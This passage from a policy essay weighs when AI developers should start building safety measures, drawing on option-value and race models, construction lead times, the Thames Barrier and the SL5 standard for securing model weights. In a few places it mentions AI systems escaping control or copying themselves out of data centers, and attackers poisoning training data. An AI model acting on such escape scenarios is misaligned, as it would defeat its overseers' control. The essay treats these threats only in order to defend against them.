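Gans's reasoning is more useful for choosing which safeguards to adopt early. It favors safeguards that a company can easily change and can learn about only through use, such as a procedure for halting a training run.

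### The deaths that delay would cost

In reply to the argument for delay, Bostrom says that the status quo is also deadly. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes, their risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the probability that it kills everyone, building it increases average remaining life when

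$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

or when $x$ is below about 97 percent. If success would extend the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit is 33 percent.

Most people who want a delay still want superintelligence eventually, or at least want to keep the choice open, so Bostrom's timing model is a better test. It assumes that the probability of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, at a continuous rate $r$. People die at a rate of $m_0 = 1/40$ a year before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful one. The launch date that gives people the most remaining life on average is

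$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or immediately if this is negative. At $t^*$, the extra safety from waiting a little longer just balances the extra deaths. The table shows some of his results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
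| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and safety research is slow but not hopeless. Even after a long delay, the recommended launch can be very dangerous. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the formula implies launching after 9.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 19 percent.

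The results are also sensitive to the assumptions. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year makes it best to wait 29 years. Adding the assumption that life after superintelligence is twice as good makes immediate launch best again.

The constant death rate also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. It implies that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day in a population of about eight billion is closer to 0.8 percent a year. The true rate for people alive today will rise as they age, but in a model that accounted for this, the best wait would be longer in many of these cases.

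In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety research can speed up once a fully capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best pause after that point in this model is often a few months to a few years. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

The main objection to the models is that they take a person-affecting view, which here means they count only the welfare of people alive today. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have gone extinct if they had.

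Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. He also argues that governments give far less weight to future generations than to current citizens. That may be true, but giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. In earlier work, he found that if future generations count fully, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk.

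Bostrom shows that delay does serious harm, which a calculation of option value must include. He does not show that, for anyone who cares much about future generations, this harm outweighs the value of waiting. Even if we accept his assumptions, he gives developers no reason to postpone a safety plan, because a short pause at the critical moment would work only if the developer already had reliable tests, secure weights and someone with the authority to stop.

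### When rivals will not wait

Waiting also risks letting a rival build superintelligence first. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Under standard option theory, uncertainty should make them wait. Tan tries to explain why the United States and China seem to be speeding up instead.

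In his model, deployment costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is aligned and creates value $V$, of which the country that deploys second gets a share $S$. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country $D$. The payoffs for the leader and the follower are

$$L = (1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad F = S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

The catastrophe term is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels out when the country compares the two. If the winner takes everything ($S = 0$), a country prefers to lead whenever $V$ is greater than $I/\pi$, however bad the catastrophe would be.

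Suppose that $\pi = 0.8$, $V = 4$, $I = 1$ and $D = 20$. The leader's expected loss is 1.8 and the follower's is 4, so each country is better off by 2.2 if it leads. That difference would be the same if the catastrophe were ten times as bad. Tan calls the range in which countries race despite expecting a loss the "suicide region".

When the two countries compete, waiting still has value for them together, though neither can get that value by waiting alone. Tan assumes that $\pi$ rises with time spent on safety research. If both countries waited until it reached 0.95, the leader could expect to gain 1.8 and the follower to lose only 1, so both would be better off.

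A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to race. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, leading reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 2. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to lead. A similar worry about less responsible competitors helped lead Anthropic to end its pause pledge.

Tan's model depends heavily on the assumption that the follower gets almost nothing. If the two countries shared the value equally, the incentive to race would disappear. Making the leader liable for the damage would also weaken the incentive, though the leader would have to put up money in advance, because nobody could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Reliable monitoring could help while the follower was clearly far behind, but once the follower was close, it might prompt the leader to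 deploy early.

The observed race is only weak evidence for this mechanism, because governments that thought catastrophe unlikely would also speed up, without being trapped. But if Tan is right, competition weakens the case for unilaterally postponing AGI and strengthens the case for preparing early, because a developer that may have to deploy sooner than it would like also needs its safeguards to work sooner.

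## Lead times and the latest date to start

A safeguard's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it works, and its need date is the date by which it must work. The latest start date is the need date minus the lead time. If a safeguard takes four years to build and must work by January 2035, its latest start date is January 2031. A developer that waits until January 2032 to start will finish a year late, even if it used the extra year to learn exactly which safeguard to build.

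Lead time is the time it takes to prepare a safeguard, not the time it takes to switch on one that already exists. A developer may be able to stop a training run within minutes, but only if its engineers have a tested procedure and somebody has the authority to order the halt. Writing the procedure, settling who has that authority and giving outsiders a way to verify the halt all take much longer. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that protects London from storm surges, is a similar case. Its operators can close it for a single high tide, but Britain took nearly thirty years to plan and build it.

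### The critical path

The lead time is the length of what project managers call the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Suppose a safeguard needs a year of design, then 18 months of construction, then six months of testing, while staff training takes a year and can happen alongside. The lead time is three years. Training the staff twice as fast would not shorten it, and the training could start two years after design begins without delaying anything.

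Spending more money shortens only some of the steps. If the developer pays enough to halve the construction time, the lead time falls to two years and three months. But testers cannot start until the thing they are testing exists, however much they are paid, and an experiment meant to show that a safeguard holds up for six months will still take six months.

Long critical paths are common in industry. Majd and Pindyck (1985) noted in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* that the engineering, prototypes, testing and final tooling for a new line of aircraft can together take eight to ten years. A new underground mine usually takes at least five or six.

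### When waiting may leave too little time

In the earlier example of a plan that costs 10, committing now was worth 5 and waiting a year was worth 10, assuming the developer could still carry out the plan after waiting. If there is only a chance $p$ that enough time will remain, and the developer will know whether it does before paying, waiting is worth $10p$. This is better than committing now only if $p$ is more than one half. The arithmetic is the same as for a permanent loss during the wait, so $p$ must again be much higher for waiting to be better when the plan is likely to fit.

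The minimum $p$ is also higher if the developer can't tell beforehand whether it will finish in time, because it will sometimes pay 10 for a plan that comes too late. Waiting is then worth $15p - 5$, and $p$ has to be more than two thirds.

A developer that waits risks running out of time as well as suffering a permanent loss during the wait. If it has a 70 percent chance of having enough time and, independently, a 70 percent chance of avoiding such a loss, waiting is worth 4.9 in the original example. Together, the two risks are just enough to justify committing now, although neither would be enough alone.

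All of this assumes that a developer starting now will certainly finish in time. If its chance is only 90 percent, committing now is worth 3.5, and waiting is better whenever $p$ is above 35 percent. If the chance is below two thirds, committing now has a negative expected value. A developer in that position needs either a plan it can build faster or a later need date.

### When the need date is uncertain

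Nobody knows exactly when safeguards against superintelligence will have to work, so their latest start dates are uncertain too. Let $N$ be the uncertain need date and $L$ a fixed lead time. Each year of starting too early costs $c$, which includes the money tied up in an idle safeguard and the lost chance to choose a better one. Each year of starting too late costs $d$. The expected cost of starting at date $s$ is

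$$c\,E[\max(N-L-s,\,0)] + d\,E[\max(s-(N-L),\,0)].$$

Putting off the start by one more day saves a day's worth of $c$ if the latest start date is still ahead, and costs a day's worth of $d$ if it has passed. The developer should therefore keep waiting until

$$P(N-L \le s) = \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

The best start date is the $c/(c+d)$ quantile of $N-L$. If being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early, that is the tenth percentile, when there is a one in ten chance that it is already too late. The median is right only if the two are equally bad. If the best date has already passed, the developer should start immediately.

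Suppose the need date is equally likely to fall anytime between January 2030 and January 2040, and the lead time is three years. The latest start date then falls between January 2027 and January 2037. These dates illustrate the rule and are not a forecast for AI.

| Cost of a year late compared with a year early | Quantile | Best start date |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | January 2032 |
| 3 times as much | 25% | July 2029 |
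| 9 times as much | 10% | January 2028 |
| 99 times as much | 1% | Early February 2027 |

With the nine-to-one ratio, starting in January 2028 has an expected cost of $4.5c$. Starting a year earlier raises it only to $5c$, but waiting for the median raises it to $12.5c$. A developer that plans around its best guess of the need date can therefore face a much higher expected cost than necessary, even if that guess is reasonable.

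The rule fits catastrophes poorly because it treats being nine years late as nine times as bad as being one year late. If an AI system has escaped control for good, another year without the safeguard may make little difference. Suppose instead that being late by any amount causes the same loss $D$. Waiting then makes sense only while the yearly chance of passing the latest start date, given that it has not yet passed, is below $c/D$. In the illustration, this chance starts at 10 percent and rises. If $D$ is twenty times $c$, waiting through 2027 saves at most $c$ and loses $2c$ on average, so the developer should start in January 2027 instead of a year later.

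Lead times are also uncertain. If the lead time in the illustration is equally likely to be one year or five, the average is still three, but the tenth percentile moves from January 2028 to January 2027. Construction schedules are often this unreliable. Pindyck points out in a paper on nuclear power plants that the cost of large, slow projects can be harder to predict than their payoff. Often the only way to find out how long something takes is to begin it, which is a reason to begin the least familiar steps early.

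### Construction time in economic models

Economists disagree about whether long construction times strengthen or weaken the case for waiting. In Majd and Pindyck's 1987 model, a firm can build a factory for $6 million but can spend no more than $1 million a year, so construction takes at least six years. The value of a finished factory keeps changing during construction. The firm can pause at any point without penalty, so each payment gives it the option to make the next one.

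In their main example, the firm should not start until a finished factory would be worth at least 11.02 million, about twice the present value of the construction costs. If the firm could build the factory instantly, the threshold would be 8.6 million. Doubling the uncertainty about the factory's value raises the threshold from 11.02 million to 24.53 million. On these numbers, a firm facing a long build and an uncertain payoff should be very reluctant to begin.

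Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange reached a different conclusion in their 1996 paper *Investment Lags*, finding that greater uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner when building takes several years. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains Ben Bernanke's 1983 idea that a firm able to build instantly should consider only how bad the bad news might be. If the news is good, the firm can build at once and collect the same profits from then on as a firm that had built earlier. But a firm that needs several years to build will miss some of those profits if it waits for good news before starting.

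The two models differ in what waiting costs. Majd and Pindyck assume the firm loses a fixed percentage of the factory's value for each year of delay, however uncertain that value is. More uncertainty therefore makes waiting more useful without making it more expensive. Bar-Ilan and Strange let the firm abandon a project that goes badly, which limits its losses but not its gains. More uncertainty then raises the average profit from having a project ready, so waiting costs more.

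Later work supports this explanation and shows that a long lead time does not always mean a firm should hurry. *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013) found that the usual results reverse if the project is reversible enough or grows fast enough. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) modified Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and found that, when the lag is long enough, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls.

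*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company, which is closer to the problem of safeguards because the company has to meet demand and can decide only when to build and how much. The model assumes that a kilowatt of unused capacity costs 100 dollars a year and a kilowatt of unmet demand costs 250. If a power station takes one year to build, raising uncertainty about demand from almost none to a great deal delays the next station by about a year, but if it takes eight years, the same increase brings construction slightly forward.

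The reason is that a company that can build quickly worries mainly about having a power station it does not need. One that needs eight years to build also worries about running short, since it can do little about a shortage once it comes. The two worries roughly cancel out. If the company does not discount future costs, uncertainty has no effect on timing once construction takes more than about ten months. If demand also grows steadily, the paper's formulas imply that the company should be short of capacity 100/350, or about 29 percent, of the time. This is the same fraction, $c/(c+d)$, as in the quantile rule.

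A developer that lacks a safeguard when it needs one is like the electricity company that runs short, but it may be unable to buy protection from a neighbor, and its losses could be far greater than two and a half times the cost of idle equipment. The result for long construction times therefore seems a better guide to safeguards than Majd and Pindyck's high threshold. But the effect of uncertainty in the electricity model is small, so the result doesn't show that uncertainty is a strong reason to start early. Starting early is worthwhile mostly because the losses from being late are large.

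Majd and Pindyck's model is more useful for deciding how much to commit at once. The project value needed to justify continuing falls from 11.02 million at the start to 5.21 million when half the money is left to spend, and to 1.82 million when only the last million is left. A developer can likewise pay for design work and decide later whether to pay for construction. Majd and Pindyck also describe earlier work by Roberts and Weitzman, in which the early stages of a project work like a pilot and can be worth paying for even if the whole project looks like a loss.

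### London's flood defences

London has faced such decisions about floods since the 1950s. In January 1953 a North Sea surge killed more than 300 people in the UK but largely spared London. In 1954 a government committee under Lord Waverley recommended that a structure to close off the Thames during a surge "should be urgently investigated" (The Tidal Thames, *The Thames Barrier*, 2019). Serious progress came only after another review by Hermann Bondi around 1966, which the Environment & Society Portal attributes to a devastating flood in Hamburg in 1962.

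Parliament authorised the barrier in August 1972. It became operational in 1982 and officially opened in May 1984, according to the IET's *As the Thames Barrier reaches 40 officials say it will need adaptations*. Britain therefore took about 29 years after the flood to get a working barrier, but more than 19 of those years passed before Parliament authorised it. The lead time from authorisation was about ten years, including the project's overrun.

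The Waverley report favored a barrier that could stay open for ships, according to Water Power Magazine, and Britain eventually built one with movable gates. The years of delay therefore do not seem to have taught Britain which kind of defence to choose. The engineers may well have produced a better design than they could have in the 1950s, but London had no barrier in the meantime and was lucky to avoid a disastrous surge.

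The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, now plans further ahead through its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012. The plan sets out several "pathways" of defences and a procedure for switching between them as climate projections change (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021). The planners' paper *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* includes a chart of decision points and their lead times, so the agency can see how long it can leave each choice open.

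The Environment Agency's largest choice is what to do about the Thames Barrier. It has seven options, including upgrading the barrier, adding areas to store flood water and building a new barrier further downriver. Whichever it chooses has to work by 2070. The original plan allowed the agency to decide as late as 2050, but the revised plan requires a decision by 2040 to leave time for planning and approval before construction, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The 2070 deadline did not change, so the time allowed between the decision and a working defence grew from 20 years to 30.

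Need dates can change too. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) lists the deadlines in both versions of the plan. The deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier moved from 2065 to 2050, while the downstream deadline stayed at 2040. Within about a decade, the planners found that one part of the work was due 15 years earlier than they had thought and that they had to decide about another part ten years earlier.

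Meanwhile the agency is taking cheaper steps that keep its options open. Until 2035 it will safeguard land that later defences may need, according to the *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme*. It also plans to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, which will make the barrier last longer, according to the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*. This gives the agency more time to choose a later defence.

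The hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises this "wait-and-see attitude" in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, noting that the barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood. The agency replies that it used the higher scenario in the official projections of sea level rise and that deciding by 2040 leaves enough time. Planning for faster sea level rise than expected is much like using an early percentile of the need date, so the agency's method is sound. Cloke's concern is still reasonable, because 30 years will not be enough if the government again takes 19 years to give permission.

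### From flood defences to AI

The Thames planners work backwards from need dates to give each part of their plan its own deadline, instead of asking whether it is too early to commit to the whole plan. They keep several options open until each deadline and revise the deadlines as they learn more. AI developers could do the same for weight security, alignment methods and the authority to halt training, which have different lead times and may have different need dates.

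The Thames planners can much more easily predict when they will need each defence, though, because sea levels rise slowly and people have measured them for a long time. Even so, one obvious indicator, the number of times the barrier closes each year, has been erratic. The IET reports that the builders expected two or three closures a year, but that there were six or seven a year by the mid-2000s and generally about two a year in the 2010s. AI developers have a much shorter record and no agreed measure of how close they are to a system that their safeguards could not control.

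Floods also leave survivors who can build better defences, and the disaster in Hamburg helped London prepare without suffering the same fate. A catastrophe with superintelligence might not leave such survivors. The quantile rule with a steady yearly cost is therefore a reasonable starting point for flood defences, where damage can recur and be repaired, but following it may mean starting too late on a safeguard against losing control.

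Developers can delay the need date, when safety measures must be ready, by pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. A single developer cannot delay it much if its rivals carry on. Developers can also use AI to shorten some steps on the critical path, such as writing and testing software. But the progress that makes AI more useful for this work also brings the need date closer. If better AI takes a year off the lead time but brings the need date forward by two years, developers have to start a year earlier.

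## How long it takes to secure model weights

How long a developer needs to secure its model weights depends on who might try to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) described five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attacker it should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracked passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

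| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Hacker groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers, in routine operations | Intelligence agencies, in attacks the top nations can mount more than 100 times a year |
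| SL5 | Leading cyber powers, in top-priority operations | The handful of attacks that matter most to the most capable states |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND says that a system at SL4 would likely stop most of its attackers, but only that a system at SL5 could plausibly do so.

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It warned that some of the work could take years. RAND generally advises developers to finish one level before investing in the next, but says a developer that has to climb several levels within a few years should start on the slowest measures of the higher levels while it is still working on the lower ones.

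The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, SL5 would make theft harder without preventing it.

### What takes years

The most detailed evidence on lead times comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of its standard, was published in March 2026 and covers only the measures that a developer must plan years ahead. It states that keeping SL5 possible by 2028/2029 "requires starting now". The goal is for developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. The standard assumes an attacker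 with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars.

Secure buildings take a long time to prepare because they must contain the information that computers leak through radio waves and power lines. The draft borrows the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, which call for continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and for shielding installed during construction. It also confines each isolated group of machines that holds weights to a single building, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. A developer's choice of site and design today therefore affects whether it can reach SL5 later. Ordinary data centers are unlikely to qualify unless they were designed to, since Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that existing standards rarely recommend sufficient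 control of such emissions outside classified settings.

AI chips need features that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around the chip. Engineers have to design these features in before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A developer therefore has to persuade the vendor to include them while the chip's architecture is still being settled, or wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop, and that current commercial chips fall short partly because vendors do not design them to withstand physical attacks. Developers could work around one of the gaps by running only combinations of operations that they have already checked for leaks. This would avoid waiting for the vendor but might complicate the engineering.

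Developers also need trusted staff. Under the draft, employees with the closest access to the weights go through a detailed background check, interviews and intensive monitoring. Only they can enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. A developer therefore needs enough vetted people to run a data center before it can activate SL5. Private companies have fewer ways than a government to check someone's past, and the draft leaves open whether they can do it well enough without classified contracts or new legal powers. If they need a new law, the lead time includes the time to pass it. Using the government's own clearance process may not help. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) called US clearances too slow for the AI industry, which also relies on many staff who are not US citizens.

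Someone who tampers with a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other defence, so the developer also has to secure its supply chain. It has to identify its suppliers, write security requirements into their contracts, make sure subcontractors meet them too, and inspect what arrives. In her talk, Thiergart said there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so developers would have to compensate with other defences.

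Attackers can also tamper with training data, and nobody can yet reliably detect this when the attacker is skilled. The draft says developers should isolate and screen all outside data and fund research on better detection, but acknowledges that the necessary breakthroughs may never come. Because reliable detection depends on a discovery, nobody can calculate the latest date by which work on it must start.

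### How reliable is the estimate?

The draft came out in March 2026, about 22 months before the start of 2028 and 46 months before the end of 2029. If developers had to start then to be ready in that period, the lead time is roughly two to four years. A developer that started in October 2026 would be ready seven months later than one that started in March. Activation takes another six months, so a developer that wants SL5 in force on 1 January 2029 has to finish preparing and make its choice by July 2028.

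Thiergart and colleagues do not give a duration for each step, so outsiders cannot check which steps are on the critical path. Their target also seems to have moved. In May 2025 Thiergart wanted developers to have the option within three years, and ideally sooner, but by March 2026 the target was 2028/2029. The draft allows six months for activation, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's page at its parent organisation, allows three to six months. This is unsurprising for a project that nobody has done before, but it suggests treating the dates as targets.

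The authors also work to promote SL5, which gives them a reason to stress urgency. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Thiergart as founder and chief executive of Security Level 5, an organisation whose mission is to give developers the option of reaching SL5.

Other sources agree that the work takes years, though not all of them are independent of one another. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, also wrote a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly but would probably need years to secure hardware supply chains and facilities, and it cites a single source for both claims. The best support for a long lead time is that some steps are physical, since a developer cannot add a feature to a chip after it has been manufactured. There is therefore good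 evidence that reaching SL5 takes years, but not enough to tell whether it takes two or four.

### Preparing without activating

SL5 is the clearest case for preparing early to keep an option open, because many of its disadvantages begin only when the developer activates it. Until then, the developer's researchers can work much as before, and it can sell access to its best models over the internet. After activation, the protected models would run on a network with no outside connections, so the developer would probably have to give up that income. According to the draft, this would matter less to a developer close to fully automating AI research, because more of a model's value would then come from using it internally.

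In the earlier example, a plan cost 10 and yielded 30 with a probability of one half. Suppose that the plan is SL5, that it yields 30 only if a leading state makes a serious attempt on the weights, and that preparation accounts for 2 of the cost and activation for 8. Doing everything now is worth 5, as before. Preparing now and activating only if the threat appears is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (30 - 8) - 2 = 9.$$

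A developer that does neither gets nothing, because it cannot build SL5 in time once the threat appears.

The advantage of preparing first depends on how much of the cost comes later. If preparation costs 8 and activation only 2, preparing first is worth 6, hardly better than doing everything now. This is a concern because the developer has to pay for shielded buildings and special chips before it can activate anything. It can limit the expense by adding the protections to data centers and chip orders it already planned to pay for, but only if it acts before the designs are final.

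The calculation also assumes that the developer gets at least six months' warning. Let $s$ be the chance of getting that warning, and suppose that without it the thief succeeds before activation. With the original costs, preparing first is worth $11s - 2$, which is better than doing everything now only if $s$ is above about 64 percent. With the costs reversed, $s$ must be above about 93 percent.

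RAND notes that most advanced intruders go unnoticed for years, so a developer that waits to detect an attack will probably not get that much warning. It would do better to tie activation to the abilities of its own models, which it can measure. Under the draft, each developer would set the capability thresholds at which a model needs SL5 protection, and would have to activate SL5 at least six months before it expected a model to reach one.

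Much of the preparation would be useful whichever danger turned out to be real, because it would help against thieves, saboteurs and AI systems that try to copy themselves out of the data center. The draft does not yet include measures designed specifically for misaligned AI, but expects them to overlap substantially with the defences against states.

### Where developers stand

Developers appear to be well short of SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Her estimate was informal, based on her contact with the companies, and they have had more than a year to improve since. But the task force's page still describes the industry's best practice as below SL5, and the task force expects developers to automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless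 they change course. According to MATS, Thiergart's team is building prototypes of SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard that Anthropic used before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The standard, which is close to SL3, was meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies, employees and broad state-sponsored campaigns, but not against states using novel methods on a particular target. Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level theft later, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. The paper criticizes Anthropic for giving only a vague indication of the resources it would devote to that protection.

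Other commitments were weaker. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reports that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models with comparable dangers. The paper describes earlier versions of their frameworks, so either company may have done more since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to stopping cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

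The 2028/2029 date is the task force's goal and does not bind any developer. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but the draft states that being thanked in it does not imply endorsement.

The same International AI Safety Report reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable thieves are the least likely to be caught. Weights can also leak by accident. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

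The US government is still drafting its recommendations for AI data center security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft for public comment in the summer of 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal briefing. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 standard and another on a RAND standard for SL3. The SL3 talk suggests that practice in the middle of RAND's scale is not settled either.

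### Could AI speed up the work?

AI could speed up much of the work of securing software. Nevo notes that a leading AI company may have up to billions of lines of code, far too many for people to check by hand. He wants researchers to develop tools that rewrite insecure programs and prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended. AI is well suited to helping with both tasks.

Faster software work shortens the lead time only if software is on the critical path. AI might also help engineers design chips and buildings, but it can do less to speed up construction, manufacturing or a change in the law.

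Attackers will have AI too. Nevo expects them to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who have to test each one and get approval before using it on critical systems. In May 2025, Thiergart cited a case in which someone had already used an OpenAI model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first, but they have to fix every important one because an attacker may need only one.

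A developer that uses AI to check its security code also has to be confident that nobody has tampered with the AI. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could plant inputs designed to mislead it. AI may shorten parts of the work, but a developer that delays its start because it counts on this is taking a large risk.

### Could a government do it faster?

Nevo proposes a national effort that the White House would coordinate over two to three years. Governments have advantages over companies, including classified techniques for making hardware tamper-resistant and the power to change the rules on vetting staff. Intelligence agencies could also test the defences every quarter with the methods a hostile state would use.

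Under his plan for facilities, the government would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, then build small prototypes that can run models but not train them, and finally build full-scale facilities for tens of billions of dollars. The prototypes would train staff and reveal design problems before most of the money was spent. They could also house a model that its developer found, only after training, to be too dangerous for an ordinary data center. This would give some protection to a developer that started late, but only if a prototype were ready by then, and the weights could still be stolen before the move.

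Nevo also argues that companies will not invest enough on their own, because they bear only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages a model, and a company that pays for much better security may fall behind rivals that do not. Government money or rules could change that. But his schedule is about as long as the task force's, so it gives no reason to think the government could wait for a crisis and then catch up. He writes that if national security depended on protecting these systems tomorrow, the country would be "years away" from being able to do it. His schedule also does not allow for delay before the work starts. Britain took 19 years to authorise the Thames Barrier and then about ten to build it.

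### What if the ideas leak anyway?

A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, examines these insights, which are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

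One of the main defences in the SL5 draft limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief who gets past every other defence still cannot take a whole model out quickly. This protects weights better than it protects training methods, because frontier models take up terabytes of storage. At an illustrative limit of one million bits per second, copying out a four-terabyte model would take about a year, but copying out a page that describes a new training method would take a fraction of a second.

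Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. On that trend, if a rival two years behind stole all the algorithmic ideas it lacked, it could train the same model with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

A rival that steals only the ideas behind a model still has to train its own, which takes chips, data and time, whereas one that steals the weights can use the model almost immediately. Leaked ideas therefore reduce the benefit of SL5 but do not remove it. If a rival would need a year to turn stolen ideas into an equivalent model, protecting the weights gains the developer up to a year.

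Protecting weights also helps protect ideas, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as the foundation for protecting ideas and add further measures. Like the task force, they advise organisations that may eventually need the highest security levels to plan the slow parts now, including buildings, staff vetting and supply chain checks. Nevo co-wrote the study, so it does not independently confirm the task force's view.

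Thiergart gives another reason for strong security even if rivals have caught up. Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, a short interruption could cause a developer to fall behind, so rivals would have more reason to sabotage the developer. SL5 should protect the weights from tampering and destruction as well as theft.

### Would isolation slow safety research?

Isolation would probably slow some safety research. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so they need direct access to its weights. Under the draft, they would have to do this work on the isolated machines, where they could run only tested and digitally signed code. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so they could not write a few lines, look at the result and try something else. Outside experts examining a model on site would need the highest level of vetting or a constant escort.

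The draft reduces the burden by letting researchers work on less dangerous models outside the isolated area. They could also test new code elsewhere on the protected network without a full human review, as long as the experiment did not need direct access to the protected weights. The restrictions would not apply before activation, so preparing for SL5 need not slow safety research.

Once SL5 is active, though, the restrictions would fall on the most capable models, which safety researchers most need to study because results from weaker models may not carry over to them. The task force has not solved this problem and lists as an open question whether the proposed checks on code are practical for interpretability work. A developer could find out by isolating one current model and asking its interpretability team to work under the SL5 rules for a few months. If the team could not do its job,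 the task force would still have time to change the rules, and the developer could have the most useful research tools tested and signed before it activated SL5.

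## How long it takes to build laws, regulators and international verification

A frontier developer can start building a secure data center on its own, but it cannot pass a law that binds its rivals or send inspectors into another country. A safety plan that depends on either needs an institution, which takes five stages to build. People with the power to act must agree that they want it, then turn the agreement into a legal text that states who must do what. The institution must hire staff who can judge whether companies or countries are complying, and equip them with technical means such as tests, standards and instruments. The lead time ends with the fifth stage, first enforcement, the date from which the institution can punish or stop someone who breaks the rules.

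The stages can overlap or change order. For example, some of the technical means of verification came before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), new ways of checking missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped make that treaty possible.

### Laws

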